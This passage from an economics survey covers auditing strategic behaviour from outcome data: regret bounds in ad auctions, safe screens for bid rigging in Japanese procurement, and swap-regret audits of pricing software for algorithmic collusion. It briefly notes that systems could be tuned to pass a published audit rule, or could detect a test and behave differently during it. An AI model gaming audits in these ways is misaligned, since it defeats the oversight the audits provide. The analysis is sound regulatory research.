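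Nekipelov and colleagues suggested that high regret on Bing is a sign that a bidder is still learning, but in the experiment it was also a sign that a bidder had a low value. If the same is true on Bing, some of the inferred values are too high, and advertisers bid closer to their true values than the 60% figure suggests. The comparison is limited because the experiment involved people, while the Bing accounts probably used software. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017) adds that frustrated advertisers can leave a real auction, whereas the players in the experiment were paid to stay.

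Jalaly and colleagues also note that minimising regret as a share of payoff favours high values, because the same loss is a smaller share of a larger payoff. They expected that minimising the absolute amount of regret would correct the estimates for low-value players. But Nisan and Noti's 2018 procedure already does this, and it still overestimates those players' values.

Another remedy is to average all candidate values, with less weight on those that imply more regret. The same two researchers use this method in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), assuming that bidders are more likely to play in ways that give them less regret. The weighted average was consistently more accurate than the lowest-regret point and the equilibrium methods, both in the ad-auction experiment and in an earlier experiment with simple two-player games.

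The average depends on how quickly the weight falls as regret rises. In the constructed example with a lowest-regret value of 1.4, suppose the candidates run from 0 to 5. The average is 1.58 if the weight drops by 63% with each additional 0.01 of regret, and 2.05 if the same drop takes an additional 0.04. The experiments support the method for human players, but an auditor of unfamiliar software would have no true values to use in choosing between these rates.

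### Predicting bids, and doubts about the objective

An analyst who doesn't know bidders' true values can still check whether the model predicts their later bids. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) did this in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, using two weeks of Bing records on several thousand bidders and 13 popular keywords. They estimated each bidder's value with the weighted average, which they found steadier than the lowest-regret point. They then assumed that each bidder adjusts its bid every hour in the direction that would have raised its payoff in the previous hour, and estimated the size of the adjustments from past bids.

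When conditions were stable, the learning model's average error over the last tenth of each bidder's record was 12.0%. The best machine-learning model, which used only past bids, had an error of 10.4%. A model in which bidders always chose the best reply to the previous hour had an error of 27.4%.

Noti and Syrgkanis then trained the models on night-time bids and predicted daytime bids, on days when the daytime bids were clearly higher. The learning model's error was 16.5%, against 19.1% for the best model that used only past bids. A neural network that was also given the data on clicks and costs predicted almost as well as the learning model. Much of the learning model's advantage may therefore come from those data rather than from the assumption about regret. A good prediction also doesn't prove that the estimated value is right, because an adjustment size fitted to past bids can partly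 offset an error in the value.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that advertisers care only about clicks and cost. Noti and Syrgkanis added a term to their model for how far an ad's visibility was from a target level, and fitted the target and the strength of the effect for each bidder. This improved the predictions for 68% of bidders and cut the median error from 9.3% to 7.8%, but for 13% of bidders the error rose by more than a tenth. The predictions were for hours that the researchers had not used to fit the model, where extra parameters do not automatically improve accuracy. They call the result strong evidence that advertisers also value being seen.

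An auditor who leaves out such a motive can get a bound that is precise and wrong. Return to the example in which zero regret put the value of a click between 1 and 2. Suppose that the higher bid would also have put the ad at the top of the page in an extra 10% of auctions, and that the lower bid would have done so in 10% fewer. If each appearance at the top is worth w to the advertiser, the two inequalities become

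0.02v + 0.1w ≤ 0.04 and 0.03v + 0.1w ≥ 0.03.

With w at 0.1, a click is worth between 0.67 and 1.5. With w from 0.3 to 0.4, a click may be worth nothing, so the records that seemed to show a value of at least 1 per click also fit an advertiser who cares only about being seen. The original lower bound came from assuming that w is zero, which these two comparisons can't test.

### What the auditor needs to know

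To calculate what a different bid would have brought, the auditor must know the auction's rules, including the scoring coefficients, and every rival's bids. The researchers who studied Bing had access to the platform's data. Noti and Syrgkanis used a Microsoft system that estimated clicks and costs at 12 multiples of each actual bid, from 0.1 to 5. An outside auditor who sees only which ads appeared could not make this calculation.

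Jalaly and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this information for an auction run by the property website Zillow, where estate agents bid to appear beside listings. Zillow had logged the advertisements it displayed, but not when or why an agent lost. The researchers simulated each day's auctions, using traffic forecasts adjusted for the day of the week. Their bounds therefore depend on the simulation as well as the assumption of low regret.

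Budgets also made it harder to infer an agent's value. In the six markets that Jalaly and colleagues studied closely, agents bid 23.9 per thousand displays on average but had budgets of only 8.9 per thousand (in disguised units). Many different bids would therefore have spent an agent's whole budget, differing only in how many displays they bought. An agent that already got as many displays as its budget could buy had no regret, whether each display was worth a little more than its price or a hundred times as much, so low regret in that case places no upper limit on the value.

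Hartline describes a method that doesn't require complete records of what other bids would have brought. If the software sometimes tries bids at random, and the auditor knows how often it tries each one, the auditor can use the outcomes of those trials to estimate the missing ones. If the software tries a bid one time in twenty, the auditor counts its outcome twenty times. The resulting bounds have sampling error, and the auditor has to get the probabilities from inside the software or from its owner.

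The method also requires a stable value, so Nekipelov and colleagues assume that a click is worth the same to the advertiser all week. They found a few listings whose average bid exceeded the inferred value, and they suggest that a market shock may have changed the true value during the week. A shorter period makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer auctions to analyze.

Even with complete records, the calculation holds rivals' bids fixed, although in a real market their software would react to a different bid. A bidder might accept fewer clicks this week so that its rivals' software learns to bid less next week, and the auditor would record regret for a strategy that benefits the bidder later. Hartline shows that a player can exploit some common learning rules in this way. Software that satisfies a stricter condition, low swap regret, resists such manipulation in simple games,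 and audits of pricing algorithms for collusion use that condition too.

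## Public procurement: tests that competitive bidders always pass

In Japanese public procurement, it is easy to find out what a different bid would have brought, which auditors of ad auctions struggled to do. An authority invites firms to bid for a building contract, and the lowest bidder wins and receives the price it bid. All the bids become public afterwards, so anyone can check whether a firm would still have won with a bid 1% higher. But outsiders don't know what the work would have cost the firm or what it expected its rivals to bid.

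*Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) used such records to bound the share of bids that could be competitive. The bidders were construction firms, and the researchers designed the bound to help regulators decide which firms to investigate for bid rigging (an agreement among firms about who will win).

### The missing close bids

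The records cover about 7,100 auctions that Japanese municipalities held between 2004 and 2018, and about 78,000 that the national Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation held between 2001 and 2006. The researchers subtracted the lowest rival bid from each bid and divided the difference by the reserve price, the most the authority would pay. The result is negative for a winning bid and positive for a losing one.

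Most contests were fairly close. In the municipal auctions, half of all losing bids exceeded the winning bid by less than 2% of the reserve price. Yet in both sets of records, very few losing bids were almost equal to the winning bid.

If firms left this gap by rounding their bids to convenient figures, it would appear at every price level, but it is much smaller among bids below 80% of the reserve price. It also disappears if one removes the lowest bid from each auction and compares the others. The winners cannot have bid low in the hope of renegotiating later, because the contracts tie any later increase to the original bid.

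Collusion is a more plausible explanation. Japan's competition authority accused four groups of firms of rigging bids in the national auctions. In three of the groups, the gap disappeared once the investigation began. It remained in the fourth, the makers of pre-stressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

### Why a competitive bidder would have raised its bids

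In a hypothetical example, a firm bids 100 in each of 1,000 auctions and wins 300 of them. If it had bid 101, it would have won 297. Its revenue would have fallen from 30,000 to 29,997, but it would have had three fewer contracts to carry out. The higher bid would therefore have increased its profit unless each contract cost it 1 or less, which is 1% of the original bid. An auditor who assumes that costs exceed half the bid would reject the hypothesis that the firm was competing.

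The general rule has the same form. Let D be the firm's chance of winning, D′ its chance after raising its bid by a fraction ρ, and c its cost as a share of the original bid. The higher bid is no improvement if

(1 + ρ − c) × D′ ≤ (1 − c) × D,

which means that c is at most [D − (1 + ρ)D′]/(D − D′).

Sometimes the auditor doesn't need to estimate costs. If the firm would have lost only two contracts by bidding 101, its revenue would have risen to 30,098 for less work, so no cost of zero or more could explain why it bid 100. Chassang and colleagues' simplest test relies on the fact that a competitive bidder can't increase its revenue by raising its bids. They point out that the test depends on costs never being negative. When the bidders are buyers, such as advertisers, the value of the purchase to them has no natural upper limit that could play the same role.

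Considering lower bids gives a second limit on the firm's cost. Suppose the firm would have won 450 auctions by bidding 98. Cutting its bids would then have raised its profit unless each contract cost it at least 94. No cost can be both at most 1 and at least 94, so no cost would make this firm competitive. The two limits complement each other because a high cost can explain why a firm didn't cut its bids, but makes it harder to explain why the firm didn't raise them.

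### What the bidders expected

These calculations assume the firm knew the recorded success rates when it bid. But a firm acts on its expectations, which the auditor never sees and which may change from one auction to the next.

Chassang and colleagues show that averages are enough, because if firms' expectations are not systematically wrong, a firm's average estimate of its chance of winning with a 1% higher bid must, over many auctions, come close to the share it would have won at that bid. This is true whatever the firms know. They may know their rivals' costs exactly, know only their own, or be unsure even of those, and their costs may move together or change for every contract. Earlier tests usually assumed a particular information structure, meaning a description of who knows what, for instance that each firm knows its own cost and that the costs are unrelated.

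The auditor must select the auctions by facts that the firm knew when it bid, such as the industry, the town or its own bid. Selecting only the auctions that the firm won would spoil the comparison, because its success rate in those is 100%, which it never expected. The firms must also learn the results of past auctions. They need not be in equilibrium, because a version of the result holds for firms that learn with low regret, the condition that researchers used for ad auctions.

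One assumption does restrict the firms' circumstances, namely that winning a contract today does not change what the next one will cost. The assumption fails if the first job leaves the firm short of workers or if the firm learns from it.

### How many bids could be competitive

Cartels often include only some firms or some contracts, so judging a whole industry as competitive or not is of limited use. Chassang and colleagues instead bound the share of bidding histories that could be competitive. A history is one firm's bid in one auction and what the firm knew at the time. It is competitive if no other bid would have given the firm a higher expected profit from that auction.

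The bound can be generous. Suppose a firm wins 300 of 1,000 auctions and would have won the same 300 with bids 1% higher. It may have been certain which 300 it would win and which 700 it would lose. A firm sure to lose at either price gains nothing by raising its bid, so all 700 losing bids could be competitive. From this comparison alone, the auditor can conclude only that the competitive share is at most 70%.

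In less extreme cases, a computer searches for the mixture of expectations that matches the recorded averages and makes the largest share of bids reasonable at some permitted cost. The researchers allow for sampling error so that the true share exceeds their figure at most 5% of the time. This figure is an outer bound, which they could tighten by matching the averages separately for every level of bids and costs, but that would take more data and assume more sophisticated bidders.

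The city of Tsuchiura illustrates the method, because earlier research had found evidence of collusion in its auctions before October 2009. In those auctions, bidders would have won almost as often if they had bid 0.08% more, while bidding 2% less would have raised their success rate from 22.6% to 66.2%.

| Alternative bids considered | Largest possible competitive share |
|---|---|
| 0.08% higher | 87% |
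| 0.08% higher, or just low enough to break a tie | 86% |
| Both of these, and 2% lower | 40% |

The last figure assumes that firms bid at least 2.5% above cost, which depends on what profits the auditor considers normal. By the rule for lower bids, a firm whose costs were above about 97% of its bid had no reason to make the 2% cut, so without assuming some minimum profit, the auditor could rule nothing out from the cut alone. Earlier estimates of profits on Michigan road contracts range from 0.1% to 24% above cost, so a firm could dispute the 2.5%.

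When the researchers pooled all the municipal auctions or all the national ones, the higher bid alone revealed very little uncompetitive bidding, probably because each pool mixed competitive firms with others. They therefore also tested the 30 most active firms in each set of records individually. The bound was below 100% for 18 of the municipal bidders, with a lowest value of 86%, and for 24 of the national bidders, with a lowest value of 71%.

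An earlier working paper, *Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2019), put the competitive share of the firm with the 71% figure at no more than 15%. That calculation also assumed a limit on how much a firm could know about its chances in a particular auction, and the later paper dropped this assumption. The two calculations differ in other details, so the dropped assumption may not explain the whole change, but a regulator who saw only the first figure would have overestimated what the records could prove.

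Other evidence supports reading a low bound as a sign of collusion. In three industries that the competition authority investigated, the bound was higher after the investigation than before. In the municipal auctions, the bound was lower for bids of at least 90% of the reserve price than for bids below that level, as we would expect if cartels raise prices.

### Safe tests

A regulator can turn the bound into a test by flagging any firm whose largest possible share of competitive bids falls below a threshold. In the 2019 paper, Chassang and colleagues call a test safe if a competitive firm is certain to pass it, given enough records, whatever its costs and private information. The threshold test is safe because a firm fails only when no permitted combination of costs and expectations would make enough of its bids competitive. A competitive firm passes because its actual costs and expectations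 are a permitted combination that does so.

With limited records, the protection is incomplete. If each innocent firm has a 5% chance of failing, a regulator who tests 1,000 of them may flag about 50. The protection also depends on the limits the regulator sets on costs. A firm whose costs were 40% of its bid could compete honestly and still fail a test that accepts only costs above 50%. That limit may be reasonable for a bridge but not for a product that costs almost nothing to copy, which complicates audits of pricing software.

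Passing the test does not show that a firm is innocent. Suppose a cartel member bids 100 in 1,000 auctions and wins 300. It would have won 270 with bids of 101 and 360 with bids of 98. Any cost from 88 to 91 would make its bids competitive, so an auditor who doesn't know its cost cannot distinguish it from an honest firm, and it passes. If its true cost is 60, however, bidding 98 would have raised its profit from 12,000 to 13,680, and only the agreement with its rivals explains why it didn't bid 98.

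Failing the test does not prove collusion either. A firm that misjudges its rivals year after year may fail, and the test does not distinguish a secret agreement from rivals who have learned to compete less hard without one. Chassang and colleagues doubt that mistakes explain the Japanese records, because random errors would tend to fill the gap above the winning bids. They also doubt that the records can be explained by how one contract affects a firm's bids for the next. A firm short of workers has more reason to raise its bids, and a firm that learns from each job has more reason to cut them, so each explanation makes one of the two suspicious patterns harder to understand.

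### Letters to 107 firms

Two of the researchers, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), then told firms that they had failed a test and observed how they responded, in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*. They used a different test from the one for missing bids because the ministry now gave each proposal a quality score of 100 or more and awarded the contract to the firm with the highest ratio of quality to price.

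Their test compares the prices bid by narrow winners and narrow losers. Among competing firms, chance decides who wins a near tie, so the two groups should on average have bid the same price. A cartel can disturb this balance. Suppose it picks as winner a firm with a quality of 120 and a price of 100, a quality-to-price ratio of 1.2. A partner with a quality of 150 must bid more than 125 to lose. If it bids 126, it loses narrowly with a price 26% above the winner's. A second test compares the ratios of firms that bid nearly the same price.

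Kawai and Nakabayashi applied both tests to more than 4,000 firms, using auctions from April 2015 to March 2017. At least one test was failed by 1,143 firms, and after inspecting a graph for each firm they kept the 240 with the clearest evidence. They sorted these into 26 groups of firms that often bid against one another, paired the groups and chose one from each pair at random. In February 2019 they wrote to the 107 firms in the chosen groups and sent nothing to the other 133. The letter explained the tests, showed the firm its own graph beside that of a paving company that had taken part in bid rigging, and listed the auctions behind the result.

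Among firms that had failed the first test, the price gap between narrow losers and winners fell from 2.0% to 0.3% in the groups that received letters, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the other groups it fell only from 1.9% to 1.4%. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers recalculated it for every way they might have assigned the letters. The actual difference was more extreme than about 95% of these. The results of the second test moved in the same direction, but chance could easily explain the change.

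Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price, although prices should have fallen if the cartels had broken up. In the groups that received letters, losers began to bid above the reserve price more often, even though such a bid cannot win. The ministry gives these bids either a quality score of 100, the lowest possible, or no score. In the example, such a bid would lower the partner's ratio from 1.19 to below 0.8, and the auditor would no longer have a near tie to examine. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably kept colluding and hid the evidence.

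That conclusion is an inference from bids, since no firm confessed. In an earlier draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) wrote that they could not completely rule out a breakdown of the cartels. But they reported that narrow winners had won less work in recent weeks than narrow losers, both before and after the letters, as one would expect if the firms were taking turns. The difference was visible in three of the six time windows they tried.

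### When the cartel knows the test

With the information in the letters, the firms could pass the test without competing. An auditor who publishes an exact rule for AI systems runs a similar risk, because a developer can adjust a system until its records pass without changing the conduct the rule is meant to detect. The 2023 draft advised regulators to be careful about sharing details when firms can easily hide the evidence. In the 2024 version, Kawai and Nakabayashi put more weight on using several tests together. The firms passed one test by submitting bids that could not win, which is a well-known sign of collusion that another test would catch.

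Secrecy is less important if the test makes collusion harder even for firms that know it. In the 2019 paper, Chassang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for safe tests. A cartel holds together because each member expects the others to retaliate if it cheats, and a badly designed test can strengthen that threat. If the regulator fines a whole industry for suspicious bids, the members can threaten to bid suspiciously after anyone cheats, and the cheater can't avoid the fine. If the regulator instead applies a safe test to each firm separately, a cheater can always avoid the fine by bidding competitively from then on. If the fine is large enough, every firm makes sure it passes the test, so none expects to be fined. The fine then does nothing to hold the cartel together, so any collusion that survives would have been possible without the test.

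*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) extends this theory to safe tests, which competitive firms pass with a probability approaching one. Safe tests never give a cartel new ways to collude, and according to the paper they can make every form of collusion unravel in some settings. In the 2019 model, the regulator runs the test only after infinitely many rounds of bidding. The *Online Appendix* to a revised version (Ortner, Chassang and Kawai, 2025) uses a fixed testing date instead.

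The gap in the Japanese bids may result from an earlier adaptation. In standard theories of collusion, a designated loser bids just above the designated winner, which keeps the winner from raising its bid. Regulators treat frequent near ties as suspicious, so a cartel has reason to keep its bids apart. But with a gap, the winner could profit by raising its bid, and the cartel must use some of its gains to restrain it. If the losers bid closer to the winner again to hide the gap, each could win the contract by lowering its bid slightly, and the records may fail the test for lower bids.

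The experiment with the letters does not contradict this theory, because the proof requires a large penalty and the letters threatened none. The experiment does show that passing a test may cost a cartel little. The proof rules out new forms of collusion but does not establish that prices will fall by any particular amount, and a regulator who must act knowing only bounds on the harm would want to know that amount.

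## Pricing algorithms: auditing for competitive behaviour when costs are unknown

An auditor of pricing software has less information than an auditor of Japanese building contracts. Nobody publishes how much an online shop would have sold at a different price, and the shop's cost per unit is private. Software may also keep prices high without any agreement among the firms that use it, so an investigator may find no meetings or messages to use as evidence.

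### How software arrives at high prices

In a widely cited simulation, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors (2020) made copies of a learning program compete on price over many rounds. The program, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn now and later. It usually posts the price with the highest estimate and occasionally experiments with others. Each copy was set only to maximise its own profit and could take the previous round's prices into account. The copies settled on prices above the competitive level and sustained them by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. Hartline points out that someone reading the source code of such a program would find no intent to collude.

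Programs with no memory of the previous round can't punish a rival, but they can still reach high prices by mistake. They treat the profit from each price as if it came from an unchanging source, but it depends on what the rival is charging at the time. In one simplified market that Hartline describes, prices were competitive when the programs received data on what every price would have earned, and too high when they received only the result of the price they had posted.

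Researchers disagree about how often pricing algorithms learn to collude outside simulations. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a study of German petrol stations, where prices rose substantially after both firms in a two-firm market switched to algorithmic pricing. It also cites a re-examination of the 2020 simulation, which concluded that the simulation does not provide enough evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude. An auditor does not have to settle this dispute if the records can reveal high prices regardless of their cause.

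### The profit a seller gives up

Suppose a shop has one rival. As long as the rival keeps its current price, the shop sells 20 − p units a day at a price of p. Economists call this relationship the shop's residual demand. The shop charges 14 and sells 6 units a day. If each unit costs it 4, its daily profit is 60. At a price of 12 it would sell 8 units and make 64, so it makes 4 a day less by charging 14.

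The shop may still be better off charging 14. If the rival responded to a price cut by cutting its own price, demand for the shop's product might fall to 16 − p, and the shop could then earn at most 36 a day. Software that accounts for retaliation will keep the price at 14. If the rival's software works the same way, both prices stay high.

Hartline, Long and Zhang designed an audit to detect this sacrifice. They count a seller as competitive if its price is roughly the most profitable one given its rivals' current prices. Software that maximises long-run profit in a market where rivals retaliate may fail this standard. The audit therefore measures conduct against one objective, maximising profit on the assumption that rivals do not react.

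A seller that falls short of the standard is not necessarily colluding. It may be charging a high price in the hope that others will follow, or it may not know the best price. According to Hartline, an observer can't tell these two sellers apart, and neither is competitive.

### Swap regret

Research on ad auctions compared a bidder's earnings with what the best single bid would have earned. Hartline, Long and Zhang show that this comparison is too weak to rule out collusion, using an example with two sellers whose unit costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each customer values each product at some amount between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely. In equilibrium the sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55.

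Suppose instead that seller 2 charges 0.66 and that seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 1 charges those customers 0.30 and matches its rival's 0.66 for everyone else. It earns about 0.178 per customer, whereas the best single price, about 0.52, would have earned it 0.177, so it has no regret by the ad-auction measure. But if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, its earnings from those sales would have risen from about 0.158 to 0.171 per customer. Seller 1 was holding back from undercutting its rival, but the measure does not show the loss because profit from the other customers offset it.

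Swap regret, also called calibrated regret, reveals the loss because it treats each price separately. For each price that the software used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned most in the same rounds, and then adds up the gains. For a seller with unit cost c, swap regret is

R(c) = Σp maxq (1/T) Σt πt(p) × [(q − c) × xt(q) − (p − c) × xt(p)],

where T is the number of rounds, πt(p) is the probability that the software posts price p in round t, and xt(p) is the demand at that price.

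This measure leaves sellers free to use what they know. A hotel may charge more on weekdays because its rivals and its guests are busier then, and its prices will move with its rivals' prices without any collusion. But if a seller's prices show that it can tell customers apart, it must use that knowledge as profitably as it can. The audit can't detect knowledge that the seller never acts on, so Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that a seller could pass by ignoring information that would have led it to lower its prices.

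The weaker measure also fails when no seller has private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller manipulates a rival that uses common learning software. Both sellers charge prices above the equilibrium in a fixed share of rounds and earn more than in any equilibrium, yet neither has lasting regret against the best single price.

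In an example from Hartline's survey, a player manipulates software that ranks its actions by their total past earnings. The player spends the first half of the game making one of those actions unprofitable. In the second half, that action is the software's best reply, but its accumulated losses stop the software from choosing it until the end, while the player profits. Software with low swap regret avoids this manipulation because it keeps a separate record for each action. When it switches to a new action, it soon detects that another would do better.

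If every seller has low swap regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller would gain by changing its price, even given what that price reveals about the others' prices. Low swap regret for one seller is not enough, because a rival can still lead that seller to charge high prices. The rival would then have high swap regret, so an auditor who tested both sellers would catch the rival.

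### The test and how much data it takes

In the 2024 audit, the seller's software keeps a transcript of each round's posted price, the quantity sold and the probability it gave to each possible price. The auditor uses the software's own experiments to estimate demand at prices it didn't post in a given round, as in Hartline's method for ad auctions with incomplete records. The software must therefore try every price occasionally, which a developer can ensure by setting a small share of prices at random.

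The auditor then calculates swap regret at every cost in a range considered plausible, takes the lowest figure and adds a margin for error. If the total is at most twice a chosen threshold r, the seller passes. With enough rounds, a seller whose true regret is at most r will very probably pass, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail. The test gives no guarantee for regret between r and 2r. A seller with too little data fails because the margin for error is large, whereas the safe tests for procurement favour the firm when data are scarce.

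The number of rounds that is enough for these guarantees is

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × h/r)² × (1/m + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, h the highest price, m the lowest probability with which the software tries any price, and α the accepted chance of error. Suppose there are ten prices up to 1, the threshold is 0.05, the software tries each price at least 0.25% of the time, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of error. The formula then gives about 107 billion rounds, which would take software that set a new price every second more than 3,000 years. If some price is always at the minimum probability, the margin for error is so large that even a seller with no regret would fail before about 27 billion rounds.

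Setting random prices more often would reduce these numbers, but it would also lower the seller's profit and so add to its regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the bound on the number of rounds is large and consider the audit better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. They leave the development of a test that needs fewer rounds to later research.

### Prices the software never tried

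A seller may have innocent reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00 or avoiding the number 13. Such a seller, however competitive, can't pass the 2024 audit without changing its software. The 2025 audit removes this obstacle by bounding the demand that the auditor hasn't seen.

The bound assumes only that a higher price never increases sales. Suppose the shop in the constructed example has a unit cost of 8 and can charge 12, 13, 14 or 15. It nearly always charges 14, has occasionally tried 12 and 15, and has never tried 13. It sells 8 units at 12, 6 at 14 and 5 at 15, so its profits at those prices are 32, 36 and 35. At 13 it would sell between 6 and 8 units, for a profit of 30 to 40. Its regret for charging 14 is therefore between 0 and 4.

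Pessimistic regret is the highest regret consistent with the records. Here it is 4, but the shop's true regret is zero, because it would actually sell 7 units at 13 and earn only 35. After enough trials at 13, the auditor would know this and pessimistic regret would fall to zero. If the software had never tried a given price or any lower one, the auditor would assume the highest possible demand at that price.

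Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no method can always find the true regret when some prices are missing from the records, because two markets with different regret can produce the same records. An auditor who wants to be sure of catching sellers with lasting regret must therefore use the upper end of the range of possible regret. The paper's audit gives the lowest figure that is safe for this purpose. It puts the burden on the seller to produce evidence about its demand.

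When auditors don't know how much the seller would have sold at a given price, they assume the worst for the seller, but when the seller's cost is unknown, they use whichever plausible cost makes the seller look best.

### The effect of the cost range

In the earlier example, a shop charges 14 when demand is 20 − p. We now assume that the auditor knows the demand at every price. If the shop's unit cost is c, its most profitable price is 10 + c/2, and by charging 14 it forgoes (c − 8)²/4 in profit a day.

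| Assumed cost per unit | Most profitable price | Profit forgone by charging 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 14 | 0 |
| 9 | 14.5 | 0.25 |

If the auditor allows costs from 3 to 5, the lowest possible regret is 2.25. With a threshold of 1, the shop fails, because 2.25 is more than twice the threshold. If the auditor allows costs from 3 to 9, the lowest possible regret is zero and the shop passes, even if its true cost is 4. More sales data would not change this. To be sure of failing the shop, the auditor would have to rule out every cost above about 5.2.

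The auditor can infer from the price records that either the shop's cost is 8 or the shop is giving up some profit, and can calculate how much it gives up at any other cost. The possible pairs of cost and forgone profit form a rationalisable set like the one in the ad auctions, with cost in place of the value of a click. The auditor needs other evidence, such as the shop's invoices, to decide which pair is the true one.

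### Simulated sellers that look competitive

Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested whether ordinary learning software would exploit this gap without anyone intending it. They gave the two sellers, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, a version of Q-learning with no memory of past prices. The software could choose prices from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and experimented in 1% of rounds. They ran the simulation 100 times, for a million rounds each time.

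In most cases the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 they would have charged in the most profitable equilibrium. The higher prices raised their profits per round from 0.159 and 0.114 to 0.169 and 0.122.

Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor who flagged sellers with regret above 0.006 would flag seller 1 under a narrow cost range around 0.1 but clear it under a range that included 0.3.

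The pattern was similar when the researchers calculated regret from the true demand, with low regret at a cost of about 0.25, so the gap isn't an estimation error. The market's demand implies nearly the same cost. When seller 2 charges 0.65, seller 1's demand at any lower price p is about 0.94 − p, so 0.60 is the most profitable price for a seller whose cost is about 0.26. The software had been given the correct cost but priced like a competitive seller with a much higher one.

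The simulation shows how unknown costs can affect an audit, but it doesn't show that the full test works with a million rounds. The comparison with 0.006 leaves out the margin for error. With 19 prices and so few experiments, the formula gives a margin of about 150 at 95% confidence. No price in this market exceeds 1, so neither seller could pass the full test, whatever its costs.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang address the problem of unknown costs with a distinction from American antitrust law. Courts treat some practices, such as price-fixing, as illegal under a per se rule, without examining their effects. They judge other practices under the rule of reason, by examining the purpose, the effects and the market. The researchers propose that every seller would have to pass the audit under a per se rule, and suggest that a regulator who knows little about costs should add a case-specific inquiry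 into which costs are reasonable. A regulator could also require outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter.

Such a log would have narrowed the range in the simulation, where the sellers entered their true costs, but it would not stop a seller from entering a false cost. The 2024 paper accepted that some sellers would pass by acting as though their costs were higher than they are, on the grounds that existing law has the same gap. A case-specific inquiry would narrow the gap but lose some of the simplicity that makes a per se rule attractive.

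### Conduct in one run

The audit evaluates what the software did during the period on record. Hartline, Wang and Zhang imagine a seller whose software secretly tosses a coin at the start to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes, even if the auditor has evidence of the coin toss. They prove that no auditor could estimate the regret of the whole coin-tossing algorithm from the transcript of that run, because the transcript contains no data from the program that did not run.

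They consider this appropriate for a law about harm to customers. It also avoids a weakness of laboratory tests. The 2024 paper gives the example of Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. Pricing software could do the same in a simulated market, but an audit of real sales involves no separate test for the software to detect. However, a regulator cannot infer from a pass what the same software will do next year or in another market.

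A regulator can also infer little about a seller's purpose from a failed audit. Suppose the shop's cost is known to be between 7 and 9, and it charges 12 to attract new customers. Its most profitable price would be between 13.5 and 14.5, so its regret is at least 2.25. It fails, although its low price benefits customers. Hartline, Wang and Zhang concede that software which doesn't maximise profit may fail without being collusive, but they consider this a minor problem because profit-seeking sellers have plenty of good software to choose from. This reply applies better to a seller that has chosen bad software than to one that is deliberately pursuing growth, clearing old stock or keeping prices low as a matter of policy. A regulator could use the same calculation to check whether the seller lost profit by charging too much or too little.

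### Proposals and objections in 2026

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) proposes a method that avoids the problem of unknown costs but requires access to the pricing policy itself, so it is not an outcome audit. The auditor queries a firm's policy after learning has stopped, builds a graph of how the policies respond, and looks for shapes associated with reward and punishment. One sign is a point that unusually many paths run through, and another is a resting point that many paths lead directly into. The method needs no price history, demand estimate or competitive benchmark. Both signs were strongly correlated with a standard profit-based measure of collusion in policies learned by two kinds of Q-learning, but the correlation may not hold for other software.

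Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that audits that examine one seller at a time can miss coordination between agents built on the same model. However, their argument against regret audits applies only if honest bidders also depart from their best bids at random.

Some lawmakers would rather prevent software from exchanging information than test its results. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a complete ban on such exchanges would also exclude competitive software. Their proof starts from a player whose three actions earn 0.5, −1 and 0 for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, and −1, 1 and 0 for the other 500.

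No single action, played throughout, would earn more than zero. A player with no swap regret must choose the first action for the whole first half, earning 250. In the second half it can keep choosing that action for at most 250 rounds before its regret becomes positive, and must then switch to the second action. It therefore finishes with at least 250. It beats every fixed action because its choices vary with its circumstances. When the payoffs depend on a rival's behaviour, the player's choices contain valuable information about the rival, even though neither has sent the other a message.

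The result holds for a broad class of learning software, but only in specially constructed games, which the researchers accept may not be typical of real markets. It is a reason not to ban every implicit exchange of information, but it leaves room for narrower rules. The researchers favour statistical tests of outcomes, legal protection for software that passes them, and closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data drawn from competitors. The same three researchers developed the 2025 audit, so their support for outcome tests is not independent.

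### What the law requires

American law generally requires an agreement for high prices to count as collusion. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and in *Brooke Group* (1993) the Supreme Court described firms' recognition of their shared interest in high prices as "not in itself unlawful". Hartline, Long and Zhang note that in 1939 and 1946 the Court found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement, but that later decisions have set a stricter standard for finding it. Courts can still infer an agreement from parallel prices if other evidence tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

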